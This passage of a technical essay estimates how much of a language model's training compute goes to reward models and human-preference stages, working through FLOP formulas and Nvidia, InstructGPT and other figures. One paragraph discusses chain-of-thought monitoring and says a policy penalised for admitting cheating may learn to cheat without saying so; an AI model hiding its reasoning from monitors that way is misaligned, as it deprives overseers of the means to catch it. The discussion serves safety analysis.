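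Developers' practice is more useful for ruling out strong claims. A reward model 29 times smaller than its policy can produce a large improvement under light optimization, so the two don't need to be close in size for every kind of training. Matching sizes isn't sufficient either, since it did not protect Anthropic's smallest policies. The change from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model to Nvidia's 72-billion-parameter one might mean that developers have learned to value large reward models, or only that large language models have become free to download.

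## What share of training compute carries the values

Nvidia's reward model had nine times as many parameters as its smaller policy, while Microsoft's largest policy had almost two hundred times as many as its reward model. Neither ratio shows what share of compute went into training on human preferences, because a large reward model may score a few short answers during a small part of training, while a small one may score everything the policy writes. Calculating that share also requires the number of tokens, steps and training stages.

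Estimating this share also requires deciding what "carrying the values" means. The phrase could refer to the information about people's preferences that enters training, the network that applies this information, or the computation that trains and runs the network. As models grow, one of these can get larger while another gets smaller.

### Ten kilobytes of preferences

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable. A choice that an observer could have guessed with 90% confidence conveys about half a bit on average. Wang and colleagues trained Nvidia's reward model on 82,000 comparisons, so the choices hold at most 82,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes. At two bytes per parameter, the 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes, about 14 million times as much.

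People made only some of these choices. About 10,000 comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human ratings. The HelpSteer3 ratings ran from −3 to 3, and the researchers dropped the ties, which left six possible values. Each rating could therefore carry up to 2.6 bits, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response was preferred.

That leaves about 36,000 comparisons from other sources, including some that the researchers generated. They had a language model rewrite a prompt so that it went slightly off topic, then had a strong model answer the rewritten prompt and a weaker model answer the original. They labelled the weaker model's answer as the better one. Such pairs teach the reward model not to favour a polished answer to the wrong question. Even thousands of them add little information about human preferences beyond the rule that an answer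 should address the question.

The 10-kilobyte limit applies only to the choices. The text of the answers, the annotators' instructions and the reward model's pretraining data each contain far more information.

Most of the reward model's capacity holds general knowledge. It began as an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model. Wang and colleagues trained it on the preference comparisons in a single pass of about 320 updates, with batches of 256, and found that longer training did not help. To grade software repairs, Nvidia also used another 72-billion-parameter model, Kimi-Dev-72B, which had not learned from Nvidia's preference data. It answered yes or no to whether a repair matched a human programmer's, and the probability of "yes" became the reward.

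Preference data can therefore shrink relative to total computation while the share spent on scoring stays constant. Suppose a developer makes both the policy and the reward model 100 times larger and keeps the same 82,000 human comparisons. Writing an answer and scoring it each take 100 times as much computation, so scoring takes the same share as before, but the number of human comparisons per unit of computation falls 100-fold.

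### Deriving the scoring share

The scoring share is the fraction of reinforcement learning compute used to run the grader. A rough count of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, is enough to estimate it.

When a network processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which computes the network's output, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on the network's internal values and on its parameters. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the forward and backward passes together take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

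Let the policy have $P$ parameters and the grader $R$, and let the policy write an answer of $T$ tokens. Writing it takes $2PT$ operations and training on it takes $6PT$. A grader that reads the answer once takes $2RT$. With the size ratio $\rho = R/P$, the scoring share is

$$s = \frac{2RT}{8PT + 2RT} = \frac{\rho}{4+\rho}$$

If the grader reads only a fraction $f$ of the tokens and writes $w$ tokens of its own for each token the policy wrote, its work becomes $2RT(f+w)$. The share is then

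$$s = \frac{\rho\,(f+w)}{4+\rho\,(f+w)}$$

The table applies this formula to different size ratios. In the last column, the grader reads the whole answer and then writes reasoning of the same length.

| Size ratio | Reads everything | Reads the final tenth | Reads everything and writes as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.4% | 33% |
| 5.1 (Nvidia's 14-billion policy) | 56% | 11% | 72% |
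| 9 (Nvidia's 8-billion policy) | 69% | 18% | 82% |

When a reward model is the same size as its policy, it uses only a fifth of their combined compute, because the policy does four times as much work per token.

The count of 8 FLOP for the policy fits Nvidia's procedure, which used each set of answers for one update and had no reference copy. A KL penalty would require a frozen reference copy, adding 2 FLOP and lowering the scoring share from 20% to 17% when the grader and policy are the same size. If the policy also trained on each answer four times, the share would fall to about 7%, since the grader would still score the answer only once. The count also leaves out the prompts, which matter for tasks such as software repair, where a prompt may be longer than the answer.

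The reward model also needs training. If all the answers are about the same length, training on 82,000 pairs takes 164,000 answers times 6 FLOP, or 984,000 units. In its preference stage, Nvidia scored 1,024 answers at each of about 800 steps, which takes 819,000 answers times 2 FLOP, or about 1.6 million units. Training the reward model thus took about 60% as much compute as running it in that stage. Including this training raises the grader's share for the 8-billion-parameter policy from 18% to about 26%, if the grader reads a tenth of the tokens. The reward model is trained only once, so this addition matters less as the reinforcement learning run gets longer.

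Pretraining the reward model would add much more compute. It seems reasonable to exclude that compute when the developer downloads an existing model or builds the reward model from one it needed anyway. A developer who pretrained a 72-billion-parameter network only to grade an 8-billion-parameter policy would use most of the project's compute on the grader.

### Graders that skip the reasoning, and graders that reason

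A modern policy may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. Wang and colleagues normally showed the reward model only the answer, which made it practical to use one nine times the size of the policy. When the reasoning was unfinished, the reward model saw it and usually gave it a low score because it had not trained on such text.

Nvidia trained its main 8-billion-parameter model to work both with and without written reasoning, and gave each mode half the prompts. Suppose that an answer with reasoning has 5,000 tokens, of which the last 500 are the answer proper, and that an answer without reasoning has 500. The grader then reads 1,000 of every 5,500 tokens, and its share is 29%. With reasoning on every prompt, it would be 18%. (The lengths are invented.)

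Withholding the reasoning from the grader saves compute and may also keep the policy easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that "verbalizes its intention to cheat" is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If a reward model scored the reasoning, a policy could lose reward for admitting that it was cheating. Training might then teach it to keep cheating without admitting it.

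Monitors also use compute, which the scoring share leaves out. OpenAI relies more heavily on monitoring and isolation during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. A monitor supplies no reward, but if it reads every token, it uses as much compute as a reward model of the same size that does the same. A broad definition of the value-bearing share, the fraction of all training compute spent on teaching or applying what people want, would include monitoring. Under that definition, the value-bearing share could grow while the reward model's share shrinks.

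Graders that write their own reasoning raise the scoring share. Scoring compute adds up quickly even without reasoning, as the experiments by Raychev and colleagues show. Their judge read each story twice, once in each order of the pair, which took 4 FLOP per parameter for each token the policy wrote. Also per parameter and token, the policy took 2 FLOP to write and 6 to train, and online DPO needed another 2 for its reference copy. If the policy trains once on every pair, the scoring share is therefore $4\rho/(10+4\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the judge's parameter count divided by the policy's.

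This gives a share of 29% when the judge and policy are the same size, and 58% for the 14-billion-parameter judge with the 4-billion-parameter policy. If the trainer discards half the pairs as undecided, the policy trains less, and the share at equal sizes rises to 40%.

If a Thinking judge writes as many tokens per verdict as one story contains, it accounts for 38% of the compute when it is the same size as the policy. A developer can also take a majority vote over several verdicts. Raychev and colleagues tried 5 and 16 verdicts, but accuracy improved only modestly, so they used one verdict per order during policy training. With 16, the judge's share would have been about 78%. Generating reasoning tokens also takes longer than the operation count suggests, because a model has to write them one at a time but can read a finished text all at once.

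Scoring's shares of operations and of time can differ even more when the answers are programs. Unit tests use no model computation, so their share of operations is zero by this count, but they can still take a long time to run. When Nvidia trained on programming problems with eight of its GPU servers, checking one batch of 1,024 answers took about 1,172 seconds. Running the checks in parallel with other work cut this to 416 seconds. For software repair, running each candidate program would have been slower still, and Wang and colleagues chose the 72-billion-parameter grader partly to avoid doing so.

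Using the large grader increased the scoring compute and brought a small benefit. In a test with an early 14-billion-parameter policy, training against the large grader raised the share of repaired bugs from 38.8% to 42.3%, while training against a simple text comparison of the two repairs raised it to 41.6%.

### How much of Nvidia's training used preferences

The scoring share describes only the stages in which a grader network runs. Many developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with programmatic verifiers, so the next step is to estimate how much of that training uses human preferences. This is easy to count for Nemotron-Cascade because Wang and colleagues trained it on one kind of task at a time.

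The stages were, in order, human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. The table covers the stages up to mathematics for the two 8-billion-parameter models. The "unified" model can answer with or without reasoning, and the "thinking" model always reasons first.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Steps, unified | Steps, thinking | Longest answer (tokens) |
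|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Reward model | About 800 | About 800 | 12,000 |
| Instruction following, part 1 | Rule checker, plus the reward model for the thinking model | 2,000 | 500 | 8,000 |
| Instruction following, part 2 | Same as part 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 8,000 unified, 16,000 thinking |
| Mathematics, three parts | Answer checker | 300–600 | 300–600 | 24,000, then 32,000, then 40,000 |

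For the unified model, preferences guided between 18% and 20% of these steps. For the thinking model, the reward model was the main source of reward in 36–42% of steps and contributed to the reward in 73–84%. Including the two remaining stages lowers all these percentages, because the reward came from unit tests in programming and from the comparison with a human programmer's work in software repair.

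Steps are an imperfect measure of compute because answers differ in length. If every answer reached the maximum length and each part of the mathematics stage took 150 steps, the preference stage would account for 39% of the thinking model's steps but only 29% of its tokens. All the stages that used the reward model would together account for 78% of the steps and 56% of the tokens. If the reward model read a tenth of the tokens in those stages, running it would take about 11% of the reinforcement learning compute through the end of the mathematics stage.

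Instruction following shows why a reward model can run without having much influence. A rule checker alone gives full reward to a bad summary as long as it stays under the requested number of words, and in early experiments this made the policy worse at satisfying users. For the thinking model, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two graders:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z}} & \text{if the answer follows the instructions} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

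Here $z$ is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations above the average of the eight answers to the same prompt. An answer that follows the instructions gets a reward of 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it scores one below. An answer that breaks the instructions gets a reward of zero, however well written it is. When all eight answers break the instructions, the reward model's scores have no effect on training, though computing them takes as much compute as it does for any other prompt.

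The share of steps is also a poor measure of how much of the effect lasts. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the unified model rose from 70.0 to 90.1 in the preference stage and finished the sequence at 87.9. It kept about nine tenths of the gain through thousands of steps without a reward model. The thinking model of the same size finished at 85.8, keeping a little over three quarters of its gain. Both models lost most of this ground during the instruction-following stage.

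Wang and colleagues offer several reasons why later stages did not erase the effects of earlier ones. In reinforcement learning the policy trains on its own answers, so habits that still earn reward keep appearing in the training data. The stages' rewards also overlap, because clear, concise answers help with most tasks. The researchers kept each stage's prompts distinct and moved from general tasks to specialized ones. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately. A language model, moreover, judged the ArenaHard answers. A developer whose later rewards conflicted with people's preferences might lose much more of the earlier training.

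The order of the training stages also mattered. For the unified model, training on instruction following before preferences gave much worse results. Starting the mathematics stage from a model already trained on preferences shortened that stage, because the model wrote less repetitive reasoning. Some of the preference stage's compute therefore improved the mathematics, so counting all of it as compute for values overstates the amount.

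The estimates below count a training stage as carrying values only if its reward comes mainly from a reward model trained on comparisons. A broader definition would include every stage after pretraining, because even unit tests check for something people want, which is a program that works. That would make the share large, but it would hide the difference between checking that a program works and judging whether it should exist.

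### Reinforcement learning's share of all training

Let $\varphi$ be the share of all training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, $\lambda$ the share of reinforcement learning compute that goes to preference-guided stages, and $s$ the share of those stages' compute that goes to scoring. The preference-guided stages, including the policy's own work, then take $\varphi\lambda$ of all training compute, and running the reward model takes $\varphi\lambda s$.

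The 2022 InstructGPT paper reports training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 units, fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning for the largest policy took 60. Reinforcement learning was therefore about 1.6% of the total, a slight overestimate because the 60 units include extra training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other skills.

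All of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a reward model, so $\lambda = 1$. The reward model had 3.4% as many parameters as the policy, which gives a scoring share of about 0.85% by the simple formula. Running it took roughly 0.014% of all training compute. These estimates leave out the value function that PPO also ran and trained. Including it would change them somewhat, but not by an order of magnitude.

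Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share at some companies. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that all of DeepSeek-V3.2's training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, xAI showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. xAI has not published operation counts to support this, so the comparison is less reliable than the older figures.

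The table compares InstructGPT with two hypothetical developers. The hypothetical developers both devote a fifth of their reinforcement learning to preferences, which is also the share of steps Nvidia used for its unified model. Their reward models are the same size as the policy and read everything it writes.

| | Reinforcement learning's share (φ) | Preference-guided part (λ) | Scoring share (s) | Running the reward model | All preference-guided training |
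|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 1.6% | 100% | 0.85% | 0.014% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning at a tenth of pretraining | 9% | 20% | 20% | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| Reinforcement learning equal to pretraining | 50% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

Both developers do most of their reinforcement learning without preferences, but neither devotes a smaller share of total compute to preferences than OpenAI did, because the growth of reinforcement learning outweighs the shift to verifiers. For the second invented developer, that share would drop below InstructGPT's only if preferences guided less than about 3% of its reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish this percentage, and it could well be that low for a model trained mainly on mathematics and code.

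Small open projects can still have a very low $\varphi$. Suppose Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on a round 10 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining would have taken $6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per parameter. By the end of its mathematics training, the thinking model had written at most about 34 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per parameter, or less than half a percent of pretraining compute. A thousand further steps with 48,000-token answers would add about 0.7% of pretraining compute. Running the reward model would take about 0.06%, although it was nine times the size of the policy.

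### How the share moves as policies grow

A developer who knows the growth exponent $g$ can now calculate the scoring share. Substituting $\rho = c\,P^{\,g-1}$ into the simple formula gives

$$s = \frac{c\,P^{\,g-1}}{4 + c\,P^{\,g-1}}$$

The table starts from a policy and a reward model of equal size that process the same tokens.

| Growth exponent | Start | Policy 10 times larger | Policy 100 times larger | Scoring work per token after the 100-fold growth |
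|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% | Unchanged |
| g = 0.5 | 20% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 10 times as much |
| g = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100 times as much |

With any exponent below 1, the scoring share eventually falls towards zero as the policy grows, even though the developer uses more and more compute for scoring. Once the share is small, it falls roughly as a power law, so with $g = 0.5$ each further hundredfold increase in policy size cuts it about tenfold.

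An exponent of 1 keeps the share constant only if the reward model keeps processing the same fraction of the tokens. Nvidia raised the maximum response length in mathematics from 24,000 to 40,000 tokens during training, because harder problems needed more reasoning. Suppose final answers stay at 500 tokens while the full response, including reasoning, grows from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. If the reward model reads only the final answer, its share of the compute falls from 2.4% to 0.25%, even though it has grown in step with the policy.

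A developer can hold the reward model's share of compute constant while its size relative to the policy shrinks, by having it write longer judgments. When the policy has grown 100-fold with $g = 0.5$, its reward model has a tenth as many parameters. If the reward model reads the whole answer and then writes reasoning nine times as long, it processes ten times as many tokens as the answer contains, which brings its scoring share back to 20%. Longer judgments may not protect against overoptimization as well as more parameters would, and the mixed results with Thinking judges are a reason for caution.

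If the preference-guided stages account for a tenth of all training compute, they still account for a tenth after a smaller reward model reduces the compute needed for scoring, as long as the developer uses the savings for more training in the same stages. A claim that values take a shrinking share of compute could therefore be true if it counts only the reward model's compute, but false if it counts all of preference training.

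### A constant split that the formula builds in

The Elo fit that Raychev and colleagues made to their story-writing runs seems to indicate how a developer should divide a fixed budget between the policy and the judge. For Answer-Only judges, the fitted gain per doubling is $A = 175.8$ points for the policy and $B = 135.7$ points for the judge.

Suppose that the fit were a production function, a formula for the output that any combination of inputs would yield, and that the cost of each network were proportional to its size:

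$$\text{Elo} = E_0 + A\log_2 P + B\log_2 R, \qquad \text{budget} = k_P P + k_R R$$

Here $k_P$ and $k_R$ are the costs per parameter. At the best split, moving a dollar from one network to the other changes nothing. An extra dollar on the policy adds points in proportion to $A/(k_P P)$, and an extra dollar on the judge adds points in proportion to $B/(k_R R)$. Setting these equal gives

$$\frac{k_P P}{k_R R} = \frac{A}{B}, \qquad \text{so the policy's share is} \quad \frac{A}{A+B} = \frac{175.8}{311.5} \approx 56\%$$

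The judge gets 44% of the training compute and the policy gets the other 56%. For Thinking judges, the slopes of 119.0 and 115.6 give a split of about 51 to 49. The split does not depend on the size of the budget, so it would be the same for a small laboratory and a large one.

With a constant split, both networks grow in proportion to the compute budget, so the growth exponent is exactly 1. Any positive values of $A$ and $B$ would give this result, because the chosen formula adds the logarithms of the two sizes and compute is taken to be proportional to size. The data determine only where the split lies, so the exponent is not evidence for growth in step.

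The split in compute between the policy and the reward model also differs from the ratio of their sizes. If the reward model reads each answer once, the policy uses four times as much compute per parameter, and the best reward model would be 3.1 times the size of the policy. With the judging procedure that Raychev and colleagues used, the policy uses 10 FLOP per parameter per token and the reward model uses 4, and the best reward model would be 1.9 times the size of the policy.

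The optimum is fairly flat, and an even split would lose about 4 Elo points. Spending 80% on the policy and 20% on the judge, as happens when the two models are the same size and the judge reads each answer once, would lose about 64. Doubling the budget adds about 312 points in this formula, so losing 64 points is equivalent to wasting about 13% of the budget.

Raychev and colleagues reject this use of their fit. They describe the slopes as summaries of a sparse set of runs, not a rule for allocating compute. They also point out that a sum of parameter counts isn't a compute budget, especially when one judge writes out its reasoning and another doesn't. The fit's typical error is about 51 points, nearly as large as the predicted loss from the 80:20 split. That error was measured on the same runs used to make the fit, so it could be larger for a new combination of sizes.

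The constant split would also disappear if the sizes interacted. With an added term $C\,p\,q$, where $p$ and $q$ count the doublings of the policy and the judge beyond 4 billion parameters, the best ratio of spending becomes

$$\frac{k_P P}{k_R R} = \frac{A + C\,q}{B + C\,p}$$

which changes as the networks grow. The story-writing runs can't determine $C$, so a developer who adopted the 56:44 split would be assuming that it is zero.
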